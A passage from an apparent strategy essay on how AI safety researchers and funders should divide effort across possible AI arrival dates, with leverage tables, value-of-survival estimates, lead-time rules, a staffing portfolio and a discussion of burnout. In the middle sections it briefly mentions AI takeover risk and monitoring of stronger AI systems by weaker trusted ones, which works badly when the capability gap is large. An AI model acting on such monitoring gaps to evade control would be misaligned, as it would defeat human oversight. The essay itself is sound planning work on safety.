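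Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher now at METR, endorsed a rough division of importance in conversation with the author: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These weights fall later than his forecast at the time, which was about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. The author then assumes that effort does three times as much good before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036.

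| Period | Importance of decisions | Leverage | Product | Share of priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The leverage figures alone reverse the ranking, making the period with the least weight the highest priority and the period with the most weight the lowest. They are also the weakest numbers in the table. The author adapted them from an internal Coefficient Giving survey in 2024, which asked a slightly different question, and admits they may be totally wrong. The years before 2029 would get 15% of the attention if leverage were equal in every period, and 3% if the multipliers were reversed so that late effort did the most good.

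Some choices don't need such exact figures. The post's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and makes its holder 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. On Greenblatt's weights alone, the student gives up the 15 points of importance before 2029 and gains 18 points, which is 40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, so the degree is worth taking. But with leverage of 1.2 before 2029, the loss would also be 18 points. Anyone who thinks early effort does at least a quarter more good would therefore do better to start work straight away, and doesn't need to know whether the multiplier is 1.5 or 5.

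### Why early effort might do more good

Greenblatt first argues that each person's effort does more good if AI arrives early because few people will have worked on making it safe. If it arrives in 2028, each of them will account for a large part of what gets done. By 2040, world leaders and many others will probably have turned to the problem, and projects already under way will have had time to produce results, so one more person would add less.

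How neglected the early dates are depends on who else is preparing for them. Ord thinks the world at large does too little about early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be doing too little about late arrival. *Timelines to what?* leaves open whether the field's actual division of effort is far from the one in the table. If the field already devotes 44% of its effort to the years before 2029, the threefold multiplier is no reason for anyone to switch.

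Attention outside the field has also grown. Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, from autumn 2026, describes a White House lunch at which the major technology leaders signed a "morally binding" accord on AI safety, and reports congressional hearings and a continuing shift in public opinion. Skilled work to prepare for early arrival may still be scarce, since people still have to test models and secure data centres after an accord is signed. But politicians have started to take an interest sooner than the argument from neglect assumes.

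Greenblatt's second reason is that the near future is easier to predict. Someone preparing for 2028 can make a good guess at which companies will build the decisive systems, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office, but someone preparing for 2040 could be wrong about all three. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote his essay. Greenblatt also expects people to think more clearly about a problem that is close and concrete.

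Early arrival probably carries a higher risk of AI takeover too, which leaves more risk for people to remove. Mia Taylor and MacAskill explain why in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough research note that otherwise questions whether effort does more good if AI arrives early. If AI automates research soon, AI progress will speed up mainly through better software, which takes less time than designing chips or building factories. The most promising safeguards use weaker, trusted AI systems to train and monitor stronger ones, and these work badly if each system is far more capable than the last. Institutions would also have less warning.

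Early arrival looks safer in one respect. Today's systems gain a deep understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and a system built in 2027 will probably learn the same way. A later one might start from scratch by learning to win strategy games, and its developers would find it much harder to teach it what people want. Taylor and MacAskill take this seriously but still think the overall risk is lower if AI arrives later.

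They also accept that people worried about AI have unusual influence now. Many work at or with the leading companies, so those companies are fairly likely to adopt a new safety technique or listen to an unfamiliar concern, such as the welfare of AI systems. This access will matter less if a government takes over development, newer companies overtake the current leaders, or China takes the lead.

Greenblatt concludes that most people should focus on early arrival dates. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would if AI comes early.

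### What surviving is worth at each date

Taylor and MacAskill think this case leaves out half of the calculation. Someone who prevents an AI takeover does a lot of good if the future would otherwise have gone well, and much less if a dictator would have ended up with permanent control anyway. They therefore separate two kinds of benefit, each a product of two terms:

Takeover impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of a future without takeover

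Trajectory impact = improvement in a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

Better monitoring of AI systems has takeover impact, meaning that it makes an AI takeover less likely. Preventing a group of people from using AI to stage a coup has trajectory impact, meaning that it makes the future better if AI doesn't take over. That benefit is lost if AI takes over anyway. People arguing about leverage usually compare only how much effort reduces the chance of an AI takeover, leaving out trajectory impact and how good the future would be without a takeover.

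They then compare three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely be responsible. Progress will probably be very fast after that, while few governments have adopted AI and no binding treaty covers it. If it happens by 2035, the United States will probably still lead, but today's companies may have lost their lead to rivals or to a government project, and institutions will have had a decade to get used to AI. If it happens by 2045, China is as likely to lead as the United States. Progress will probably be slower then, and people may control human-level AI workers for some time before stronger AI appears.

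Taylor and MacAskill estimate the value of a future without takeover for each arrival date. They assume that nearly all of that value depends on reaching something close to the best possible future, and they multiply the chances of getting past four obstacles. Each chance is conditional on getting past the obstacles above it. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

| Chance of success | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
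|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold some power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Societies reflect well and reach good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
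| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

(For 2045 the note prints products of 0.14 and 0.043, which don't quite match its own rows.)

Both authors put the highest value on 2035. The first row shows how the middle date can come out best. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, if automation comes in 2027. In that case, she sees a 22% chance that a small group seizes control, because events would move too fast for institutions to stop it. For 2045, she lowers that risk to 7% but raises China's chance of gaining the advantage from 10% to 50%, and she thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. The overall risk is similar for both dates, but it comes mostly from an American coup in 2027 and from Chinese dominance in 2045.

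Taylor and MacAskill name extreme concentration of power as the main reason that early futures are worth less. Yet the row for it makes 2035 only 5% better than 2027 on Taylor's figures and 8% better on MacAskill's. The row on values adds 14% on her figures and 22% on his, and the row on reflection adds 10% and 21%. MacAskill also considers less extreme concentration of power when reasoning about values, so the same worry may account for part of that row. But the estimates for values and reflection are the least secure. Taylor calls her numbers for both illegible guesses, and MacAskill feels particularly unsure of his for reflection.

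### What the ratio means for one percentage point

On Taylor's figures, a future without takeover is worth 0.27 of the best possible future if automation comes in 2035 and 0.21 if it comes in 2027, a ratio of 1.29. On MacAskill's figures, the ratio is 1.54. If a researcher could lower the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case, that would be worth 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.0027 of the best possible future, on Taylor's figures. To do as much good in the 2027 case, the researcher would have to lower the chance by 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 points on MacAskill's.

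These thresholds apply if the two dates are equally likely. If the researcher thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, a cut of about 0.65 or 0.77 points is enough to make 2027 the better target. If 2027 is half as likely, the cut must be 2.6 or 3.1 points.

The ratios therefore weaken the case for focusing on early dates but don't overturn it. If the threefold multiplier in *Timelines to what?* measures only how much risk people can remove, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 still gives effort about twice the leverage if AI arrives early. This comparison is rough because the post and the note divide the years differently.

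Taylor and MacAskill don't defend their numbers either. They first expected the future to be more valuable the later AI arrived, because early arrival looked so chaotic, but became much less sure after considering China's growing chance of leading. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest value on the early date. In that case, the missing term would strengthen Greenblatt's case. Their main point is that anyone comparing leverage across dates has to estimate this term somehow, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that surviving is worth the same in 2027 as in 2045.

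### Which people and money suit which dates

Two people with the same forecast may have good reason to prepare for different dates. Forethought recommends that people working to prevent AI takeover focus on AI arriving within two to ten years, with direct workers focusing on the near end of that range and funders on the far end. If AI comes soon, experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately are likely to be scarcer than money. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that such people could exceed the 30–50% threshold, though they haven't measured this.

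Money is harder to use in a hurry. A funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well within a year or two, because new organisations have to hire and train people first. By 2035 funders would have had time to build them up, and there would perhaps be a long period in which donors could hire AI workers, as MacAskill and Davidson also expect. The problem is worse for people who own shares in AI companies, because those shares are likely to do best if AI comes early, when there is least time to spend the money.

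If AI arrives later, resources also have more time to grow. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources two to six times. Its leverage would grow less, because governments and other donors would also have had eight years to act, and the world would be more likely to solve the problem without the community's help.

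For work on the quality of the future, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend focusing on AI arriving more than ten years from now. The chance of avoiding takeover is higher if AI arrives later, and the expected value of such work is proportional to that chance. If the chance were 60% for an early arrival and 80% for a late one, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late case. They can't tell whether the work would achieve a larger or smaller improvement with a late arrival, because people would understand the problems better by then but would probably have less influence over the projects that matter.

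The split also applies to particular projects. Detailed safety plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. Outreach to school pupils, support for candidates in state elections and a community of safety researchers in China are more valuable if it comes late. The institute counts as a direct worker here, because it can usefully spend money mainly on salaries for people who already know the subject. A large foundation that supports the institute could have exactly the same forecast and still focus mostly on 2035.

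People also disagree about how much work should go to improving the quality of the future. *Should We Aim for Flourishing Over Mere Survival* supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, but that a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of what it could. The expected loss from failing to survive is then 20% × 10%, or 2% of the possible value, while the expected loss from surviving but falling short is 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as large. If the chance of survival were only 10%, the two losses would be equal, so the argument has little force for people who think doom is likely. The larger problem may also be harder to reduce. Greenblatt finds this argument the most appealing objection to his own view. He does not currently accept that a large share of work should go to the quality of the future, or that such work has more leverage if AI arrives later,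 but he is very uncertain about both.

### Why pessimists and optimists aim at different dates

People who think catastrophe is very likely sometimes argue for ignoring early dates altogether. If nobody can make AI safe by 2028, they reason, effort spent on that case is wasted, and it is only worth preparing for futures where AI comes late enough for success to be possible. People who think catastrophe is unlikely can argue for concentrating on early arrival instead. They expect things to go well if there is time to prepare, so most of the danger they see lies in AI arriving unusually early.

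Both arguments follow from the S-shaped success curve in Cook and Corlouer's model. Suppose a piece of work doubles the odds of success whenever AI arrives. A pessimist might put the chance of success at 2% if AI arrives early and 30% if it arrives late, while an optimist might put it at 70% and 97%.

| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2% rises to 4% | 30% rises to 46% |
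| Optimist | 70% rises to 82% | 97% rises to 98.5% |

The pessimist gains about eight times as much from working on the late case, and the optimist from the early one. Each should aim for the arrival date at which they think the odds are closest to even. This also limits Greenblatt's claim that riskier futures offer more leverage. He says the claim depends on his views about how high the risk is, and it fails for anyone who thinks early arrival is nearly hopeless. Christiano estimates a takeover risk near one half if developers build AI as fast as they can, which falls on the steepest part of the curve.

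Even at such poor odds, the early case deserves the pessimist's effort if early arrival is more than about eight times as likely as late arrival. The pessimist can also try to delay AI's arrival. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, and concludes that humanity needs more time. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Effort spent on delay does the most good if AI would otherwise arrive soon, which is the case the pessimist would have neglected. Trying to delay AI also makes the simple product less reliable, because the probability of each arrival date then depends partly on the effort.

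### What the late-2026 forecasts change

Greenblatt's weights predate METR's November report. He had already raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% in the spring, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. But according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below what METR found at Anthropic.

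Suppose the new evidence doubles the weight on the years before 2029, from 15% to 30%, and the weights on the other periods shrink in proportion. With the post's leverage figures, the early years' share of priority rises from 44% to 65%. The student now loses 30 points by doing the master's degree and gains about 15, so the degree is a poor choice even if effort does the same amount of good whenever AI arrives. Someone who trusts Naam's evidence from real research work, or shares Erdil's forecast, would raise the early weight by much less.

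The probability of an arrival date doesn't affect leverage. If automation in 2027 becomes more likely, safety techniques don't work any better in that case, and the future that follows is no more valuable. Kokotajlo and Erdil could both accept Taylor's value of 0.21 for 2027 while disagreeing about how likely automation is that year.

Other things that happened in 2026 did affect leverage. A researcher had 23 months until the end of 2027 when Taylor and MacAskill published their note in January, but has less than 13 in early December, so an 18-month project that was worth starting in January would now finish too late. The growth in political attention makes early dates less neglected. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Taylor gave China only a 10% chance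 of a decisive advantage in the 2027 scenario. If theft makes that chance higher, a future with early AI is worth less than she estimated, and her 1.29 is too low.

The leverage figures deserve at least as much scrutiny as the forecasts. Doubling the early weight raises the share of effort that should go to the years before 2029 by 15 to 22 percentage points, while replacing equal leverage with the 2024 survey's multipliers raises it by 29 to 35 points.

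## Which work can be left until later?

Suppose the institute's staff think AI is as likely to arrive in 2028 as in 2038. They might still put everyone on preparing for 2028, because work that would help in 2028 has to happen now, while work that would help in 2038 can start in 2029, once they know they still need it. *The Game Board has been Flipped* (LintzA, 2025) makes a version of this argument. Preparing for early arrival often takes little away from preparing for late arrival, so even a 30% chance of AI within four years could make the early case a top priority. The paper also argues for heavily discounting any plan that needs several years.

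### What a delay costs

Whether work can wait depends largely on its *lead time*, the time from a project's start until it has its effect. A five-year project that starts this December will be ready at the end of 2031, or at the end of 2034 if it starts three years later. The delay matters only if AI arrives between those two dates. At the 4.5% hazard rate that fits Ord's forecast, the chance of that is about 10%, so the delay lowers the project's chance of being ready in time from 80% to 70%. The project loses an eighth of its expected value, which is acceptable if the staff can do something useful with the three years.

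Delay loses more when work grows by compounding. Taylor and MacAskill, in their note for Forethought, warn that people can't put off all long-term work without losing something, and their estimate that the effective altruism community grows 10–25% a year gives an idea of how much. A new field that grew at that rate but started three years late would be a quarter to a half smaller at every later date than if it had started on time, until it ran out of people to recruit. If the field's value is proportional to its size, the delay loses between a third and a little over half of its expected value, including the eighth mentioned earlier.

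Other work has to be done in sequence. The first supervisors need training before they can train students, and states have to test each other's promises before relying on them. In Wiblin's (2026) interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually somebody thought of sawing the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people find such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time, and that many who dismiss checks on a US–China AI agreement have thought about them for less than a day.

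It is less clear how long these chains of stages usually are. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, Ord compared deep research to a skyscraper, where each storey can only be built after the one below. He was least sure of this part of his analysis, because the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most. A two-year chain can start as late as 2029 in most futures where AI comes late, but a treaty that needs ten years of growing trust would have to start earlier than that to be ready for AI arriving in 2037.

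The argument for waiting can also lead to repeated delays. Someone who dropped a five-year project on LintzA's advice in January 2025 would have about three years left today if they had continued. Forecasts have moved earlier since then, so the advice may still prove right. But if powerful AI hasn't arrived by 2029 and forecasters again expect it within three years, the same reasoning will justify another delay, and the slow work may never start.

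### How much better a slow project has to be

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Ord makes his main case for starting slow work now, using a book as his example. He estimates that planning a book, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for publication and giving readers a year or more to act on it takes about five years in total. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would be if AI were certain to come later. After *The Precipice*, he thought there was no time to write another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

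Ord's other examples took longer. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These successes were picked out afterwards, so they show what slow work can achieve but not what it achieves on average. If one attempt in ten does a hundred times as much good as a quick project and the rest fail, the average attempt does as much good as ten quick projects.

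Ord's 80% leads to a general rule. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives before the slow project is ready, and suppose the project is then worthless. A fast project does 1 unit of good whenever AI arrives, and the slow one does *G* units if it is ready in time. The slow project's expected good is *G*(1 − *p*), so it is the better choice if

*G* > 1/(1 − *p*)

This rule leaves out leverage. If work that is ready does *k* times as much good when AI arrives early, the fast project's expected good becomes *kp* + (1 − *p*), and the slow project is better only if *G* > 1 + *kp*/(1 − *p*). The last column below uses *k* = 3, the multiplier from *Timelines to what?*.

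| Chance that AI arrives before the slow project is ready | How many times as good it must be, equal leverage | The same, if early arrival has three times the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 |

Forecasters in late 2026 would choose very different rows for a five-year project. Ord belongs in the first row, since he still gave Wiblin a median of 2038 in July. Erdil's figures give a *p* of roughly 0.4 if one extends his 20% chance of expert-beating AI before 2029, or 0.2 if one extends his 2040 median for full automation. Kokotajlo gives a little over 50% before 2029, and if the hazard stayed at that level, *p* would be just above 0.8. Extending Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year the same way gives almost 0.9, and the slow project would have to be nearly eight times as good. Neither Kokotajlo nor Christiano has made this extrapolation,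 and the hazard may well fall if AI hasn't arrived by 2029, as it did in the long tail of Kokotajlo's earlier distribution.

The same test applies to much shorter projects. If Lifland and colleagues are right about the Superhuman AI Researcher, a project that won't be ready until the end of 2027 has a *p* above 0.5, so it has to be at least twice as good as one that works immediately.

That assumes the project becomes useless when the milestone arrives, which is more plausible for a technical research plan than for a treaty or an experienced civil servant. Ord suggested to Wiblin that even a superintelligence might start out like a brilliant graduate, lacking the experience, relationships and trust that senior jobs require. He thought catching up might take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If a project stayed useful for two years after the milestone, it would need to be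 2.8 times as good under Kokotajlo's hazard, instead of 5.7 times.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option, ignoring timelines, takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once timelines are considered. At his hazard rate, *p* is 20% for a five-year project and 36% for a ten-year one. With the threefold multiplier, such projects would need to be 1.75 to 2.7 times as good as the best quick alternative. His guess is plausible if people's best options are often several times better than their second best, as he believes, but he offers no data on this. Someone who puts *p* at 80% and accepts the multiplier would need a project 13 times as good as the best quick alternative, and such projects must be much rarer.

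In the interview, Ord says that a five-year project could lose as much as half its value, but that this hardly matters if it would have 10 or 100 times the impact. With equal leverage, a tenfold advantage outweighs the possible loss until *p* reaches 90%, and a hundredfold advantage does so until *p* reaches 99%. The estimate of *G* can therefore matter more than the forecast, though most people have put much less effort into it.

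### How well work carries over

Defenders of the short window can reply, as Greenblatt does, that work planned for an early arrival carries over to a late one better than the reverse. Taylor and MacAskill partly agree, because a team formed for an emergency can move on to other problems if the emergency doesn't come. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that people can switch from plans for an early arrival to plans for a late one more easily than the other way around, since a late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. Delaney makes an exception for work that can't be rushed at the end, such as building a movement.

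The 1/(1 − *p*) rule already accounts for this reply, because it assumes that the fast project keeps all its value if AI comes late. If the project keeps only half, perhaps because developers have changed how they build their models, the slow project needs to be 0.75 times as good as the fast one to be worth choosing at a *p* of 0.2, 1.5 times at 0.5 and 4.5 times at 0.8. How well fast work carries over therefore matters most to people who expect AI late, because those who expect it soon would mostly choose fast work anyway.

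Some slow work remains more useful than other slow work if powerful AI arrives early. *Timelines to what?* notes that a master's degree is fairly flexible because its holder can apply it to whatever problems arise after 2028. Research aimed at a late arrival fares worse because it is less neglected and harder to target. But neither is much use to someone who is halfway through when AI arrives.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that some long-term research is worth doing now even if powerful AI arrives before it is finished, because people could hand the unfinished programme to AI systems that might complete decades of human work quickly. Without such a programme, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. The argument applies best to basic theory, where working out the right question is a large part of the job.

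A commenter under the post thinks short timelines still make such research about a tenth as useful. If an unfinished project keeps a tenth of its value, the slow project has to be 3.6 times as good at a *p* of 0.8, instead of 5 times. The unfinished project keeps that value only if somebody trusts the AI's results and gives it the computing power to produce them. Another commenter expects company leaders to control that decision, so researchers would have to convince them of the programme's value beforehand. A third replies that outsiders could do the work themselves as long as at least one leading company sells access to its models.

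The prospect of AI that can do research is also a reason to postpone some questions. Problems that will arise only late in an AI takeoff might receive a hundred times as much work by then, most of it from AI. Ord points out in an online comment that this is uncertain. The leading laboratory might ignore the problem, AI might be slow to learn the kind of thinking the problem requires, or people might need the answer sooner than expected. If there is a 50% chance that the extra work happens and makes today's work unnecessary, today's work loses about half its value. If it also has a 20% chance of being finished too late, it keeps only 40% of its value, so it has to be 2.5 times as good as a fast alternative to be equally worthwhile.

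Delaney's point about switching is sound for people but weaker for projects. A specialist who tests AI models can start teaching in 2029, but the students will still need five years. As a compromise, Delaney suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which powerful AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That is about 2034 at Ord's hazard rate and late 2027 at Christiano's, so the two would still plan very differently.

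### Why field-building comes early and targeted work late

Ord's 2014 essay starts with a reason to put work off, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that developers never build it, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

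Three kinds of work do more good the earlier they happen. Changing course early saves a movement from building up the wrong skills. Early training and better organisation leave more years in which to use the improvement. Recruiting produces people who recruit others, and Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Gathering money, political influence and capable people is also less affected by the difficulty of foreseeing what will be needed, since these can be applied to whatever turns out to matter. He expected the best career advice to move over the decades from building the movement to gathering flexible resources and finally to specialist technical work. He thought some early research was still worthwhile because it tests whether a danger is real and gives the subject academic standing. It also helps with fundraising and recruiting, since a movement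 is hard to keep going if its subject stays abstract for long.

The essay assumed plenty of time. Surveys then put the median date for human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, about 25 to 35 years away. If one hour of recruiting leads to a hundred hours of work after 30 years, it grows by about 17% a year, which is within Taylor and MacAskill's range. After five years it has grown to only 2.2 hours. Multiplying by the chance that AI hasn't arrived by then gives 1.7 hours if *p* is 0.2, 1.1 if it is 0.5 and 0.4 if it is 0.8. So the reasoning that favoured recruiting in 2014 now favours direct work for anyone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast, but still favours recruiting for anyone who shares Ord's.

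A year after Ord's essay, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that an uncertain deadline calls for more direct work early on. Many people will get a chance to prepare for AI that comes late, but only those working now can prepare for AI that comes soon. He compared AI arriving within 20 years (*soon*) with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (*later*). If nobody knows how hard a problem is, he reasoned, each doubling of the work on it adds about the same chance of success, so an extra unit of work is worth less the more work the problem will receive in total. This gives

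Value of soon work ÷ value of later work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median estimates were that powerful AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant if it arrived soon, and that the total work on the later scenario would be ten times as large. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival came out about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was judged less likely.

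Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1% boost to a field today leaves it 1% larger from then on. Under that assumption the date doesn't matter, and an extra unit of work helps most on the problem that has received less work so far. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. The ratio fell to 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Three of the four medians came from only five estimates each, and the most extreme answers give ratios from 0.12 to 150 in the first model. He concluded only that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that work on the later problem is useful mainly for attracting more people.

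If his other medians still held, the first model would favour work aimed at AI arriving soon whenever that scenario has more than 6% of the probability, and the second whenever it has more than 25%. His 20 years end in 2035, and even Ord's hazard rate gives about a one-in-three chance of AI by the end of that year. Both models would therefore now favour that work on any of the forecasts above. This is a reason not to wait for the 2040s. But nine of the 20 years remain, enough to finish a five-year training programme, so it doesn't justify ignoring everything beyond 2028.

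Cotton-Barratt expected people to avoid work that prepares for AI arriving early, because it would probably look like a waste afterwards. Ord told Wiblin about the opposite fear, of spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete. Ord thinks people doing either kind of work should accept that a good decision can leave them feeling foolish.

### A portfolio for ten people

Suppose the institute grows to ten people and can test new AI models for dangerous behaviour, draft a law and build support for it, or run a programme that trains researchers and officials. In the table, *p* is the chance that powerful AI arrives within five years, and the hazard rate is constant.

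| Work | Lead time | Good done if ready in time | Chance of being ready if *p* is 20% | If *p* is 50% | If *p* is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A few weeks | 1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Law | Two years | 1.5 | 91% | 76% | 53% |
| Training | Five years | 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The payoffs are invented, and testing is assumed to keep its full value if AI comes late. As in the two-period spending example, the return on each task grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. The best plan therefore multiplies each task's payoff by its chance of being ready, and divides staff in proportion to the squares of those products. If *p* is 50%, the products are 1, 1.14 and 1, their squares are 1, 1.29 and 1, and the ten people split about 3, 4 and 3.

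| Chance of AI within five years | Best split with equal leverage | Best split if work does three times as much good when AI arrives within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 testing, 3 law, 5 training | 3 testing, 4 law, 3 training |
| 50% | 3 testing, 4 law, 3 training | 5 testing, 4 law, 1 training |
| 80% | 6 testing, 3 law, 1 training | 7 testing, 3 law, 0 training |

The number of people on training falls quickly as *p* rises, while the number on the law stays at three or four. With equal leverage, an institute that chose the 20% split when *p* was really 80% would do 13% less good than it could have, as would one that made the opposite mistake. The middle split loses less than 2% if *p* is really 20% and about 5% if it is 80%, so staff who can't agree on a forecast can compromise with little loss. Putting all ten people on testing loses a quarter of the achievable good if *p* is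 80% and more than half if it is 20%.

The payoffs matter at least as much as the forecast. If training did 10 units of good instead of 2, the lower of the two figures Ord gave Wiblin, the best split with equal leverage would put seven people on training even at a *p* of 80%.

This calculation also assumes that only the institute is working on these problems. Ord would rather have individuals and groups specialise, as long as somebody covers each plausible arrival date. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't drop it because AI might arrive first. If diminishing returns apply to the whole field's work on a task, all ten people may belong wherever the field has too few, even if a lone organisation would do better to divide them differently. Delaney suggests counting how much of the field's effort currently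 goes to each arrival date, which would help the institute find where more people are needed.

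## When is it right to use up health, savings and relationships in an emergency?

The institute's ten people could also do more without hiring anyone, by working nights and weekends, living off their own savings and neglecting their families. Cook and Corlouer's model gives a best average rate for using up a group's capacity like this, but an average doesn't show whether a particular person should give up sleep, a pension or having children. Anna Salamon, who co-founded a training organisation called the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) after people kept telling her that they had put parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. She wanted to know which emergencies justify that.

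### Two conditions for borrowing from the future

Salamon starts with the many ways to get more done now that leave people able to do less later, such as skipping sleep, giving up exercise, running up credit card debt and calling in favours from friends. Each works like a loan that makes sense only if the emergency ends before repayment is due, and that date differs for each resource. Staying up all night may make sense for someone with five hours to deal with a problem, but someone with a year will probably get more done by sleeping normally.

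Her other condition is an accurate map, meaning that the person knows which actions would solve the problem. A homeowner who will lose the house without the next mortgage payment knows what to do, so working overlong hours at a mind-numbing job may be a good trade. Salamon thinks such trades are usually bad without a map, even if the problem is huge and the deadline is close. Reading widely, learning skills and making friends build general abilities, which are more likely to help when nobody knows what a problem requires than whatever a person gets by sacrificing them.

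She then applies both conditions to AI. In 2022 she would not have been too surprised if the period of highest risk was either two years away or more than thirty. But she thought the maps were clearly poor, and she says her conclusion depends more on their quality than on the time-scale. For all she knew, people who were burning themselves out might contribute at least as much over five years by building up general abilities instead.

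Shorter timelines therefore don't overturn her argument by themselves. Suppose a researcher has 18 months and a plan with a one-in-five chance of being useful. Working 80 hours a week on it gives 16 expected useful hours a week. A colleague works 45 hours a week on the same plan but has time to read and reconsider, and after six months switches to a plan with a one-in-two chance. The colleague then gets 22.5 expected useful hours a week and finishes the 18 months with an eighth more than the researcher, even if neither burns out. These numbers are invented, and the colleague would finish behind if the new plan's chance were below 43%. If both had known from the start which plan would work, the 80-hour researcher would have done nearly twice as much useful work as the colleague.

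How to align superintelligence, the hardest part of the problem, still seems poorly understood. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company has no plan for doing it and isn't on track to get one, according to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026). By contrast, a team that has to test a model before its release next month knows what to do and can rest afterwards, so it meets both of Salamon's conditions.

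### Emergencies that build people up

An emergency can also improve how someone lives. Salamon compares this to how a brush with death sometimes makes people clearer about what matters to them. Someone who takes AI risk as a wake-up call might find courage, settle a quarrel they had avoided, see friends now instead of in a future that may not come, or attempt research that could surprise them. These changes add to the long-term capacity that skipped sleep and debt reduce.

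She suggests telling the two responses apart by how a person lives. Someone who has woken up keeps a home that is good for them, exercises, and studies things that help them understand the world. Someone who is borrowing relies on stimulants, has no time for textbooks, and can't take a full interest in anything new.

Her own history suggests the harm such sacrifices can do. In 2009 she told herself she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, because by then so many people would have joined that her share of the effort would be negligible. Thirteen years later she still thought her share mattered. Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait because she expected AI soon and thought she could help. She consulted everyone she knew with insight into the psychology, and most thought the decision was sound. After a while she fell into a "bleached out depression" in which it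 was hard to care about anything, including the work. This is one person's account of her own mind, and she says her view that people should not shelve such goals is the hardest of her opinions to justify. But the harm she describes took years to appear and was hard for her to notice, so feeling fine after six months of sacrifice is weak evidence that the sacrifice is safe.

### The objections to Salamon

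Buck Shlegeris, a co-founder of Redwood Research, replied under Salamon's post that a lot of burnout might be the right amount, though he wasn't confident. He thought some people would be good enough for a safety organisation to hire if they worked obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked 35. Their best plan might be to try 60 hours, even if they then burned out and left the field for good. That plan is especially likely to be best if many more people will want to do the work later, because an hour now is then worth much more than an hour in five years. The hiring bar is a threshold like the one in the earlier spending example.

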